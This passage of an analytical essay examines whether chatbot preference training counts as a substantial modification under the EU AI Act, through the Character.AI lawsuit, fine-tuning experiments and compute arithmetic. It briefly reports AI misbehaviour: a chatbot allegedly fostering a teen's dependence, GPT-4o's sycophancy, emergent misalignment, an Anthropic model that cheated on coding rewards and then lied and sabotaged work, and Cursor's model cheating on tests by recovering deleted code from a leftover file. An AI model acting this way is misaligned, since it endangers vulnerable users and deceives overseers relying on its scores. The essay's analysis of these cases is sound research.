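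Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after forming a close relationship with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. According to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*, which summarizes the complaint, she alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally dependent relationship and had not responded adequately when he spoke of harming himself. Her claims included negligence and defective design.

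No court decided whether Garcia was right. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle her case and several others, in which families alleged that chatbots had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves or had harmed them psychologically. Fortune (2026) reports that the terms weren't disclosed and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's case. It gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

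The public record therefore supports the claim that a family blamed a chatbot's responses for a death. Neither the reports of the settlement nor Hacker and Holweg's sources establish that the company left warning signs out of its feedback training, or that this omission caused the responses. Many other explanations would fit the allegations. The model could have learned to stay in character from fiction in its pre-training data or from examples in supervised fine-tuning. The instructions for a particular character could have made its responses less cautious, or the app could have lacked a filter to detect a crisis. Character.AI also had its own models, so the case may not involve a company modifying someone else's model.

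Even if the omission occurred, it might not have changed the model's behaviour. Suppose the model the companion company downloads gives a dangerous reply to 2% of crisis messages. If the rate is still 2% after the warmth training, the company has failed to fix an existing fault, but if it has risen to 6%, the training has made the model worse, perhaps because the reward model learned from ordinary chats to score agreement highly and did so in a crisis too. Hacker and Holweg's argument depends on an increase of this kind. Checking for one would require giving both versions of the model the same crisis messages, and nobody has published such a comparison for the model Setzer used.

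The example describes something that could plausibly happen. The GPT-4o episode makes it more plausible, because OpenAI itself suspected that user feedback had made the model too agreeable. But the example isn't evidence that feedback training generally has this effect.

### Fewer recommendations of urgent care

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with half a billion weights on bad medical advice and tested it before and after on 93 descriptions of urgent medical problems. The model recommended urgent care in 27 cases (29.0%) before the training and 10 (10.8%) afterwards. The experiment illustrates their argument that developers need better ways to explain why a model's behaviour changes between versions.

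These figures are experimental results, unlike the fall from 90% to 20% in the same work, which is a made-up example. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is wide, from 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points, but the result was similar when Ciaperoni and colleagues repeated the training with three different random seeds. They also trained a copy of the model on correct medical advice with the same settings, and its rate didn't change significantly, so the bad advice seems to have caused the fall, rather than the training itself. The rate fell further in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from 46.2% to 2.2%.

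However, Ciaperoni and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. They didn't use rankings, a reward model or reinforcement learning. They also deliberately chose harmful data. One training example described shortness of breath and jaw pain, which can be signs of a heart attack, and the answer blamed anxiety or muscle strain and recommended relaxing. A company that trains for warmth wouldn't normally include such answers, though its raters might prefer a soothing reply to an alarming one. The experiment shows that a modifier can make a model much worse in emergencies with training that takes little compute, but it doesn't show that preference training has this effect.

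The measurements are also fairly crude, because a program searched each answer for phrases about urgent care and could have missed a recommendation that was worded unusually. The small model already handled emergencies poorly before retraining, failing to recommend urgent care in 71% of the cases.

Ciaperoni and colleagues found that the training had changed the small model's internal activity most in the last three of its 24 layers. When they replaced the retrained model's activity in the third-to-last layer with the original model's, the rate of urgent-care recommendations went back up from 10.8% to 22.6%. When they put the retrained model's activity into the original instead, the original's rate fell by 18.3 points. Much of the retrained model could evidently still support the safer answer. This resembles the finding that training changed how strongly some reward-trained models used structures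 they already had.

Ciaperoni and colleagues also tested warning signs more directly by adding the words "but it's probably something serious" to each description. The original Llama model then recommended urgent care significantly more often. The added words had no significant effect on the version trained on bad medical advice or on another version trained only on creative writing. This may mean that even harmless training can make a model less responsive to a warning sign, but the evidence from 93 cases is weak, and there was no detectable difference between the two retrained versions.

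Medical answers can also change without any training. In another experiment, Ciaperoni and colleagues gave a different model, Steerling-8B, three short examples of confident diagnoses before each of 45 medical questions. This added an average of 0.56 expressions of certainty, such as "definitely", per answer. Ten examples of step-by-step help with tasks such as debugging code made the answers more cautious, adding 0.49 phrases per answer telling users to consult a professional.

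### When narrow training has broad effects

In the urgent-care experiment, both the training and the test were about medicine. But training on one narrow task can also make a model misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the best-known experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code without telling the user. Some of the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions that weren't about code. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced similar effects with other narrow data, including the kind of bad medical advice that Ciaperoni and colleagues used.

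Hacker and Holweg cite emergent misalignment as a reason not to judge a modification by the size of its dataset alone, because even a small amount of training can be harmful. Emergent misalignment also makes testing harder, because a company that trained its chatbot on relationship advice might not think to check what it now tells people about medicines.

Those experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but researchers have also shown the effect with reinforcement learning. Ciaperoni and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in which a Claude model learned during reinforcement learning to cheat on coding tasks by exploiting how they were scored. The model went on to lie and to sabotage work in other settings. In RLHF, the score comes from people's rankings instead. A chatbot that learns to win approval with flattery also gets its reward by the wrong means, but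 the coding result doesn't establish that flattery would lead to lying or sabotage.

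## How post-training compute compares with the original training

Hacker and Holweg's second reason for treating feedback training as a substantial modification is that it typically takes a lot of computation. It may even take enough to meet the one-third criterion, which the European Commission uses as a rough sign that a modifier has significantly changed a model. Their only figure is for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, whose post-training may have taken 40% of its total training computation. Short training runs can also have large effects, and Hacker and Holweg accept that the amount of computation is a poor guide to the risk.

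Elsewhere in the same article, Hacker and Holweg expect very few modifications to use that much compute. The two statements are consistent only if ordinary feedback training rarely comes near one third, which can be checked with simple arithmetic.

### Shares and ratios

The 40% and the one third are fractions of different things. The o1 figure is a share, meaning post-training compute divided by all training compute. The criterion uses a ratio, meaning the compute of the modification divided by that of the original training. If the share is s, the original training took the remaining 1 − s, so

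ratio = s / (1 − s).

If a modification uses one quarter of the total compute, its ratio to the original training compute is one third, since 0.25 / 0.75 is one third. A share of 40% is a ratio of 0.67, twice the criterion, and a share of 85% is a ratio of 5.7. The two measures are nearly equal for small shares. For example, a share of 5% is a ratio of 0.053. But a company whose modification took 30% of the total might think it was under the one-third criterion, when its ratio of 0.43 is above it.

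OpenAI did both parts of o1's training, so no outside firm modified the model. The figure is useful here only as a hint of how much compute a modifier might use.

### Counting the operations

Developers measure training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single additions or multiplications. The totals are huge, so people write them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁴, which is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

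A model with N weights needs about 2N operations to process one token, because it uses each weight in roughly one multiplication and one addition. This applies both to generating a token and to scoring one that already exists. Training on a token also requires backpropagation, which takes about two operations per weight to find the gradient and two more to pass the signal back to the previous layer. This brings the total to about 6N operations per token. These estimates leave out some of the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which becomes important in very long texts.

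In RLHF with a divergence penalty, every token of an answer passes through several models. If the models are all the same size, the compute required is as follows.

| Step | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| The chatbot generates the answer | 2N |
| The reward model scores it | 2N |
| The reference model calculates its probability, for the penalty | 2N |
| The training program updates the chatbot | 6N |
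| Total | 12N |

Suppose the companion company downloads a model with 70 billion weights whose maker pre-trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The pre-training took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 6.3 × 10²⁴. The company then has the model write four million answers of 1,000 tokens each and trains on all of them. At 12N operations per token, these four billion tokens take 3.4 × 10²¹ operations, about 0.05% of the pre-training compute.

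The ratio of post-training compute to pre-training compute doesn't depend on the number of weights, N. If G is the number of generated tokens and D the number of pre-training tokens, the ratio is 12N × G divided by 6N × D, or 2G/D. It reaches one third when G is one sixth of D. For this model, that is 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2.5 billion answers. The company would have to repeat its run 625 times to generate that many.

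Recipes that use more compute don't change the comparison much. PPO's additional network, which estimates the expected score, adds about 8N if it's as large as the chatbot. Training on each batch of answers four times instead of once adds 18N. Replacing the reward model with an AI judge ten times the chatbot's size adds another 18N. A company that did all three would use 56N per token, and its run would still take 0.25% of the pre-training compute.

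Training the reward model takes little compute. With 100,000 ranked pairs of 1,000-token answers, it takes 8.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, about a fortieth of what the reinforcement learning takes. DPO takes even less because it doesn't generate or score answers. For a model with N weights, it uses 8N operations per token, 6N for training and 2N for the reference model. The 7-billion-weight chat version of Olmo 3 used about 260,000 ranked pairs. If each pair contained 2,000 tokens, one pass of DPO would have taken roughly 0.01% of the compute used to pre-train the model on 5.9 trillion tokens.

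Counting chips and hours gives a similar result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an illustrative budget for RLHF on a 70-billion-weight model. The run takes 10,000 steps of 45 seconds each, or 125 hours, on 64 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and costs $9,600 at $1.20 per chip-hour. An A100 can do at most about 312 trillion operations a second in the usual 16-bit format, so the whole run can use at most about 9 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.14% of the pre-training in the example. The actual share would be lower, because real runs achieve only part of a chip's maximum speed.

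A final run isn't all that a developer pays for. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* estimates that developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs. The team behind Tülu 3, for example, ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on models with about 7 billion weights before it had its final one. If the companion company's experiments used 100 times as much compute as its final run, the total would come to about 5% of the pre-training. (Makers of base models run experiments too, so a fair comparison would add theirs to the other side.)

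### Where the 40% for o1 comes from

Hacker and Holweg cite the same textbook for the 40% figure for o1. In the current edition, the passage on post-training compute is about a different model, DeepSeek-R1, and gives a figure of about 5%. Hacker and Holweg can't have relied on that passage, because the edition appeared in 2026, after their article.

The 40% figure does appear in the next item on their reference list, Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* (2025). Nathan Lambert wrote both the post and the textbook, so this may be the source they had in mind. Lambert writes, in a single sentence of the post, that post-training can account for 40% or more of the compute used for "o1 style models".

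He gives no source or calculation for this, and he was working at the Allen Institute for AI, not OpenAI. It's best to treat the number as an informed outsider's guess about a class of models. Hacker and Holweg keep some of the doubt by writing "may have accounted for", but they apply the number to o1 itself.

In the preceding paragraph of the post, which is less helpful to their argument, Lambert says that methods such as reinforcement learning need a lot of memory but "far fewer FLOPs than pretraining" when the aim is a general chat model. He treats o1 as the point that rapidly rising costs have reached, not as a typical case. He also distinguishes preference training from a newer stage that uses reinforcement learning to improve performance on specific tasks, and expects that o1 combined special pre-training with large-scale reinforcement learning.

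If post-training took 40% of o1's compute, pre-training took 60%. Preference training alone would then reach one third of pre-training compute only if it took 20% of the total, or half of all the post-training. If it took a tenth of the post-training, the ratio would be about 0.07. Hacker and Holweg accurately describe the 40% figure as "post-training overall", so it doesn't measure how much compute RLHF used.

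The post also suggests that feedback training has a reputation for being expensive because of what people and data cost. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs about $5 to $20, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. At the human price, the 1.4 million ranked pairs behind Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 would have cost between $7 million and $28 million. He guesses, mainly from staff and data costs, that all of Llama 2's post-training cost $10 million to $20 million and that Llama 3.1's cost more than $50 million. The companion company could easily spend a million dollars on raters and ten thousand on chips, but only the computing done on the chips would count towards the one-third criterion.

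### What developers have reported

DeepSeek's figures are much firmer than the one for o1 because they cover both reinforcement learning and pre-training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Pre-training the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, took 2.8 million GPU-hours on the same type of chip. The reinforcement learning therefore used about 5.3% as many GPU-hours as pre-training, and DeepSeek would have needed more than six times as much reinforcement learning to reach one third.

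A GPU-hour of reinforcement learning usually involves fewer operations than a GPU-hour of pre-training, because chips spend much of their time during text generation waiting for weights to arrive from memory. R1's ratio was therefore probably lower than 0.053 when measured in FLOP. However, the 147,000 hours cover only reinforcement learning, not the rounds of supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

The Olmo 3 team's published account is even more useful for judging Hacker and Holweg's claim, because it reports preference training separately. The textbook quotes the team's timings for its 32-billion-weight reasoning model, and multiplying them by the number of GPUs gives the GPU-hours.

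| Stage | Chips and time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, testing four learning rates | 4 × 256 chips for 36 hours | 36,900 |
| DPO, one job | 64 chips for 18 hours | 1,200 |
| Reinforcement learning, the extended run for Olmo 3.1 | 224 chips for 21 days | 112,900 |

The account doesn't include the number of DPO jobs that ran at once. If there were four, as for SFT, DPO took about 4,600 GPU-hours, or 3% of the total for these stages. The reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards, so DPO was the only training on rankings, and it was by far the smallest part.

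These numbers omit about five days of earlier reinforcement learning, which would make DPO's share of the compute even smaller. They also omit the compute used to produce the answers and rankings that DPO learned from, and any time lost to the cluster instability that stretched the DPO stage over several days. Including these last two would raise DPO's share, but the correction would have to be very large to make DPO the main use of compute.

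According to the textbook, reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of the compute used for the most advanced models, and a single experiment in research on scaling it can now take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. The upper end is close to what the Olmo team used for its entire extended run.

OpenAI seems to have moved in the same direction. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, argues in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI probably used less total compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI calls the exact numbers uncertain, and it thought OpenAI would probably increase total compute again with GPT-6.

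SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* goes further and claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same base model, GPT-4o. It attributes 18 months of improvements to post-training and more reinforcement learning alone. If this is right, pre-training compute stayed fixed while post-training compute grew, so the ratio of post-training to pre-training compute must have risen. But this is a commentator's claim, and neither it nor Epoch AI's argument provides a measured share of compute for any of these models.

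### Composer

The highest figures come from Cursor, which makes a programming tool and trains its own coding models for it, called Composer. Cursor also resembles the imagined companion company much more than OpenAI or DeepSeek does, because it has trained at least two Composer models from another firm's open weights.

Cursor announced in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) that post-training the model had taken more compute than pre-training its base model, which puts the ratio above 1 and the share above half. Cursor used the same pre-trained model as for Composer 1 but scaled up reinforcement learning by a factor of 20. If that factor refers to compute, and if nearly all of the post-training was reinforcement learning, then Composer 1's reinforcement learning had a ratio of at least about 0.05, similar to DeepSeek-R1's, and the ratio would have risen from there to more than 1 in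 a few months. Cursor didn't name the base model or give any absolute figures.

For Composer 2, released in March, Cursor did name its starting point, Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes two phases of additional training. Cursor first continued the pre-training on data with a lot of code, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning in realistic programming sessions. A model that predicted text better after the first phase also became better at programming in the second.

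Composer 2.5 followed in May, built from the same version of Kimi K2.5. Cursor's product page, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, states in a caption that "85% of its compute goes into additional training and RL". That is 5.7 times the compute used for the original training, or 17 times the one-third criterion.

Such a ratio implies an extraordinary amount of text. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check and no divergence penalty needs neither a reward model nor a reference model, so it costs 8N per token, 2N for generation and 6N for training. If all of Cursor's additional compute had gone into training of this kind, the model would have had to generate more than four times as many tokens as Moonshot used in pre-training. (Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. N is therefore 32 billion in these formulas, but it cancels out as before.)

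This is less far-fetched for programming than for chat. In a research post with the same title as the product page, Cursor says a single attempt at a task during training can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The companion company's four billion tokens covered four million chat replies, but would cover only 20,000 programming attempts of 200,000 tokens each. Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2.

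The 85% Cursor gives for "additional training" presumably includes the continued pre-training, but Cursor doesn't divide the figure between that and reinforcement learning, and the figure doesn't appear in the research post. Cursor also doesn't say whether it compared operations, GPU-hours or money, how it estimated Moonshot's share, or whether it included failed runs and the generation of synthetic tasks. It isn't clear whether the other 15% covers only Moonshot's pre-training or also its later training. According to Interconnects, Moonshot had already put Kimi K2.5 through SFT and then reinforcement learning on coding, vision, reasoning and tasks that use tools.

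Cursor also had a reason to prefer a high number, because the caption describes Composer 2.5 as "an open base with proprietary intelligence" and a large percentage supports that description. Still, the ratio would fall below one third only if the true share were under 25%, so the estimate could be much too high and the ratio would still exceed one third.

### How much of this is preference ranking

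Composer shows that a downstream company can use far more than one third of the original training compute. This would support Hacker and Holweg's claim about RLHF and RLAIF only if much of that compute went into learning from rankings, but most of the training Cursor describes doesn't use rankings.

Cursor's main example of a synthetic task starts with a working program with a large set of tests. An AI agent deletes a feature from the program, and the model in training has to rebuild it. The reward is verifiable because it depends on whether the tests pass, and nobody ranks the results. Cursor reports that the model sometimes cheated. In one case it found a file the programming tools had left behind, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code from it. Automatic checks can therefore go wrong too, but that risk doesn't come from raters' preferences.

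Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on style. One method starts with a message in which the model could have done better, such as a confusing explanation. The training program inserts a short hint at that point and records how the hint changes the model's token probabilities. It then trains the model, without the hint, to match those probabilities for that one message. Cursor used this for behaviour ranging from coding style to how the model communicates with users. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an outside account in the newsletter The Batch, adds that the reinforcement learning rewarded brevity and elegance as well as success. Rewarding elegance resembles preference training, though neither source describes people or AI models ranking answers.

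Cursor's additional compute is so large that preference training could pass the criterion by itself even if it took only a small share. If the base model took 15% of the total compute, one third of that is 5% of the total, so preference training would need more than about 6% of Cursor's additional compute. In Olmo 3, DPO took 3% or less of the post-training hours in the table. At the same proportion, Composer's preference training would take at most 0.17 times the base model's compute, around half the criterion. Two developers with very different aims are a weak basis for a general rule, but nothing published for Composer points to a higher proportion.

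Over-optimisation is another reason to expect preference training to stay relatively small, because it limits how long a developer can usefully train on a fixed set of rankings. The company could pay for 2.5 trillion tokens of training on warmth, but its chatbot would probably start exploiting mistakes in the reward model long before the end. A developer with automatic checks can train for longer by making the tasks harder, as Cursor did when Composer began to solve most of its training problems.

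The additional compute also seems to produce a different kind of change. Rush found that reinforcement learning raised Composer 2's average success rate and also its success rate when it got several attempts and only the best one counted. He takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems instead of using familiar ones more often. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that the idea that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has is likely to remain correct only for lighter recipes, such as those that specialise a model. Training a chatbot to be warmer would normally be a light recipe.

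Post-training that uses little compute can still have large effects. The Allen Institute for AI released two versions of a small chat model, OLMoE Instruct, that differed only in their post-training. The textbook reports that the average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 between them. A modifier with a ratio of 0.0005 could change a model's behaviour more noticeably than one with a ratio a hundred times higher, depending on what each trained the model to do.

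Feedback training could become much larger if it didn't depend on buying rankings. Cursor says on its product page that it already uses customers' interactions with Composer as a reward and releases improved versions several times a day, but it doesn't say how much compute this takes. A companion app could do the same with its users' reactions. If it produced ten million replies a day, averaging 250 tokens each, and trained on all of them at 12N per token, it would reach 2.5 trillion tokens in a little under three years.

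## What European law means by a substantial modification

Compute matters to the companion company because the European Commission, the EU's executive body, uses it to help judge whether someone who modifies a general-purpose model has become a provider. The term "substantial modification" comes from a different part of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems and has no compute threshold. EU product liability law uses its own version of the term to help decide who pays when a changed product injures someone. The same training run can therefore count as a substantial modification under one law and not under another.

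All of these rules draw on an older idea about ordinary products. The Commission's handbook on product rules, the Blue Guide, treats a changed product as new if it meets three conditions, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE. The product's original performance, purpose or type must have changed in a way the initial risk assessment didn't foresee. The hazard must also be different or the risk higher, and someone must then supply the product or put it into use. Fitting a much faster motor to a factory press would probably make it a new machine, but replacing a worn belt would not.

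### The definition in Article 3(23)

Article 3(23) of the AI Act adapts this idea to AI systems. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, made after the system is on the market or in use. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or modify the intended purpose for which the system was assessed.

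A conformity assessment is a check, before a high-risk system goes on the market, that it meets the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Some systems in products that already need an outside safety check, such as medical devices and lifts, are also high-risk.

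CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then starts using the system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If none of this was foreseen in the first assessment, CERRE thinks the changes are likely to amount to a substantial modification.

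Preference training would be a less obvious case. Suppose the retailer keeps using the system for entry-level applicants but trains it on store managers' rankings of past candidates. The intended purpose is the same, so whether the change is substantial depends on whether the training affects compliance, regardless of how many rankings or how much compute it used. If the managers preferred people who live near the shop, and as a result the system now underrates qualified applicants from one ethnic group, it may no longer meet the requirements on accuracy and risk management.

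It isn't clear how strong the effect on compliance must be. Article 3(23) covers changes that do affect compliance, whereas Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, refers more loosely to changes that may affect it. An improvement could also count as a substantial modification. CERRE calls the definition direction-neutral because a change might even take a system out of the high-risk class. Under the Blue Guide, by contrast, the test is whether the hazard is different or the risk is higher.

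### Planned changes and their consequences

Article 43(4) contains an exemption that matters a lot for feedback training. When a system continues to learn after it goes on the market, the resulting changes are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them in the first conformity assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

The vendor of the hiring system could use this exemption by planning to retrain the system every month on recruiters' rankings, and specifying which data it will use and how far accuracy may fall for any group of applicants. Retraining within those limits would not require a new assessment, however often the vendor did it, but retraining beyond them could. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to write the first assessment. The retailer cannot, because the vendor wrote the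 assessment before the retailer bought the system.

After a substantial modification, the system needs a new conformity assessment. If someone other than the provider made the change and the system is still high-risk, Article 25(1)(b) makes that person the new provider. The original provider must then give the new provider information and reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects of a product that the modification didn't affect.

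Article 25(1)(c) covers a different case, in which somebody gives a high-risk purpose to a system that wasn't high-risk before. A company that prompts a general chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it hasn't changed the model's weights, because the change of purpose is enough.

The imagined companion company is probably outside both rules, because companionship is not one of the purposes in Annex III. But its advertising could change that. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* describes draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 on which systems are high-risk. Under that draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. A company that advertises its app as "a friend for the evenings" is therefore less likely to fall under the rules than one that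 advertises help with anything.

### Disputed cases

CERRE treats several ordinary changes to the hiring system, milder versions of the retailer's changes, as uncertain cases of substantial modification. The retailer might extend the system from entry-level jobs to every job it advertises, or retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, which could slightly shift its performance across demographic groups. The retailer might also use the vendor's settings page to change the scoring and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. Or the vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one.

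CERRE suggests that the Commission publish a typology of changes that may alter a system's risk profile, to make such cases more predictable. Its proposed list of changes to the model includes "post-training on new human feedback", fine-tuning on different data, distillation and unlearning. The typology also covers revised system prompts and reconfigured filters, and CERRE claims only that these changes may alter the risk profile. The typology therefore gives some reason to pay attention to feedback training, but doesn't show that such training is generally a substantial modification.

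Changing one AI system can also affect another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate each patient's surgical risk and a second to raise the alarm if a patient deteriorates after the operation. The second system uses the first one's risk scores to set its alarm threshold. If the first vendor recalibrates those scores, under a change plan it declared in advance, the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. Patients may then be less safe, although neither vendor has clearly made a substantial modification.

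Small updates can also add up. A chatbot that loses 1% of its remaining caution in each monthly update has lost about 11% after a year, even though no single update would look important. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider periodic checks on whether a series of minor changes amounts to a substantial modification, but warns that these checks would add to the burden on companies.

On the whole, CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rule. This would benefit companies that update their products often. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series of reports, though CERRE attributes the views to the author alone. The ambiguities it identifies come from the wording of the Act, regardless of who paid for the report.

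### Why general-purpose models need another rule

Article 3(23) can't apply directly to the model that the companion company downloaded, because it covers changes to systems, and a model is only one component of a system. It also tests compliance with requirements for high-risk systems, which don't apply to general-purpose models as such. Finally, it relies on a comparison between the modified system and one that the provider has already assessed for a particular purpose. A general-purpose model has no such assessment, and its maker expects people to use it for many things. CERRE sees the same difficulty even with finished general-purpose systems, which also lack an assessed baseline. Hacker and Holweg therefore have to extend the concept by analogy.

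The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has no equivalent definition. Recital 97 mentions that people may modify or fine-tune models into new models, but not how much modification this takes. Under Recital 109, someone who modifies a model has duties only for the modification, which they can meet, for example, by adding information about new training data to the existing documentation. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't impose duties on their own.

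The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and it has committed to basing its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Significant change and the one-third criterion

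Under section 3.2 of the guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Generality is the range of tasks the model can do. Systemic risk applies to the most advanced models, whose failures or misuse could do widespread harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights. A shift from caution towards warmth doesn't obviously count as a significant change in any of the three, at least outside the most advanced models.

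The European Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than one third of the compute that went into the original model. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly and to use a lot of new data, which would justify new documentation. It accepts that few modifications may currently be that large, and calls the criterion primarily forward-looking.

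The word "indicative" leaves some doubt about smaller modifications. The Commission also uses a compute threshold to identify general-purpose models, and there it explicitly allows that a model above the threshold may not qualify and a model below it may. Section 3.2 has no such passage, although the guidelines require a case-by-case assessment throughout. The Commission is more definite on its question-and-answer page, where it explains that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than one third of the original compute. A company that stayed well below one third could reasonably expect the Commission not to treat it as a provider, but it couldn't be certain that a court would agree.

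The threshold is a fraction so that it treats large and small models alike. Training compute rises with the number of weights, so a fixed number of operations would catch small changes to large models. This is a reason for the threshold to rise with the number of weights, but not with the amount of text used in the original training. If two models are the same size and one was trained on twice as much text, people modifying that one may use twice as much compute before they reach one third. The Commission gives no reason to think that the same warmth training would change that model only half as much.

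### When the modifier doesn't know the original compute

Model makers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the European Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this threshold is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk. For any other general-purpose model, it is one third of 10²³ FLOP, the level the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

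The difference can be very large. The first row of the table uses the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier compute example, and the second uses an imaginary model with systemic risk.

| Original training compute | Limit if the modifier knows or can estimate it | Limit if the modifier can't |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, no systemic risk | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, systemic risk | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

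The companion company's training run took about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations. The company would have to repeat the run 625 times to reach the ordinary limit, but only ten times to reach the fallback. The fallback is stricter for any model above the relevant level, because it assumes that the original training only just reached that level. A modifier can therefore count as a provider because the original model's maker kept its training compute secret, even though the modification itself is no different.

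### Which compute counts

The annex to the guidelines defines training compute differently for models with and without systemic risk. For a model without systemic risk, it means compute that directly contributes to updates of the model's own parameters. For a model with systemic risk, it means the cumulative compute used to train the model, including compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, even if the developer later discards some of that data.

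The difference affects RLHF because, in the earlier count, only six of the 12 operations per weight updated the chatbot. Those six clearly count, but whether the other six contribute "directly" is open to argument. If only the update counts, the company's run shrinks to about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, and the company would need to train on 5 trillion tokens instead of 2.5 trillion to reach one third of the original compute.

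Some expensive parts of preference training drop out altogether. The European Commission lists examples of compute that developers needn't include even in the broader, cumulative count:

- training a reward model, or the extra network that PPO needs
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, such as a dataset anyone can download
- evaluating the model or testing it for weaknesses
- exploratory experiments that help only through what the developers learn from them

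The last item matters most because it excludes most of the work of developing a training recipe. Ordinary preference training is therefore even less likely to reach the threshold under the accounting rules.

Compute estimates may be wrong by up to 30%. A company that reports using 30% of the original compute for a modification, which is below the threshold, could have used as much as 39% and exceeded it.

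### What a modifier would have to do

If the companion company did become the provider of a modified model, it would mostly have to produce documents. It would have to describe the modification for the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, and for any firms that build products on the modified model. It would also need a copyright policy and a public summary of training content, both limited to the data it used in the modification. A company based outside the EU would also have to appoint a representative in the EU.

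If the company released the modified model under a free and open-source licence, published its weights and charged nothing for it, it would not need the technical documentation or the representative. It would still need the copyright policy and the public summary.

None of these duties would require the company to make its chatbot respond well to someone in crisis. The technical documentation must include the results of the model's evaluation, so a regulator could learn what the company had tested. But the duties to find and reduce dangers don't apply to a model without systemic risk.

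The obligations for models with systemic risk apply to a modifier if the original model has systemic risk and the modifier crosses the threshold. The European Commission then presumes that the modified model has systemic risk too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change those risks.

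The company could also become a provider without modifying anything. Suppose a developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly prohibits its use on the European market. If the company builds that model into an app and sells the app in the EU anyway, the Commission considers the company the model's provider.

### The same training by the original provider

The one-third criterion applies only to downstream modifiers. In section 2.2 of the guidelines, the European Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pre-training run. Any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle, whether before or after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the guidelines are more explicit about this than the earlier draft.

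Meta's 15 retrained versions of Llama 3.1 for its social chatbots would therefore not be new models under this approach, however much compute they took, and neither would OpenAI's sycophantic update of GPT-4o. The companion company could train the same starting model on the same rankings and be subject to a different rule because it isn't the original provider. The original provider must still keep its documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, continue to assess and reduce that risk after every update.

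It isn't always clear which company has modified a model. When a customer trains a model through OpenAI's online service, for example, OpenAI keeps the weights. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or the customer made the modification. On that view, a customer that considerably changed a model's behaviour might not count as the modifier.

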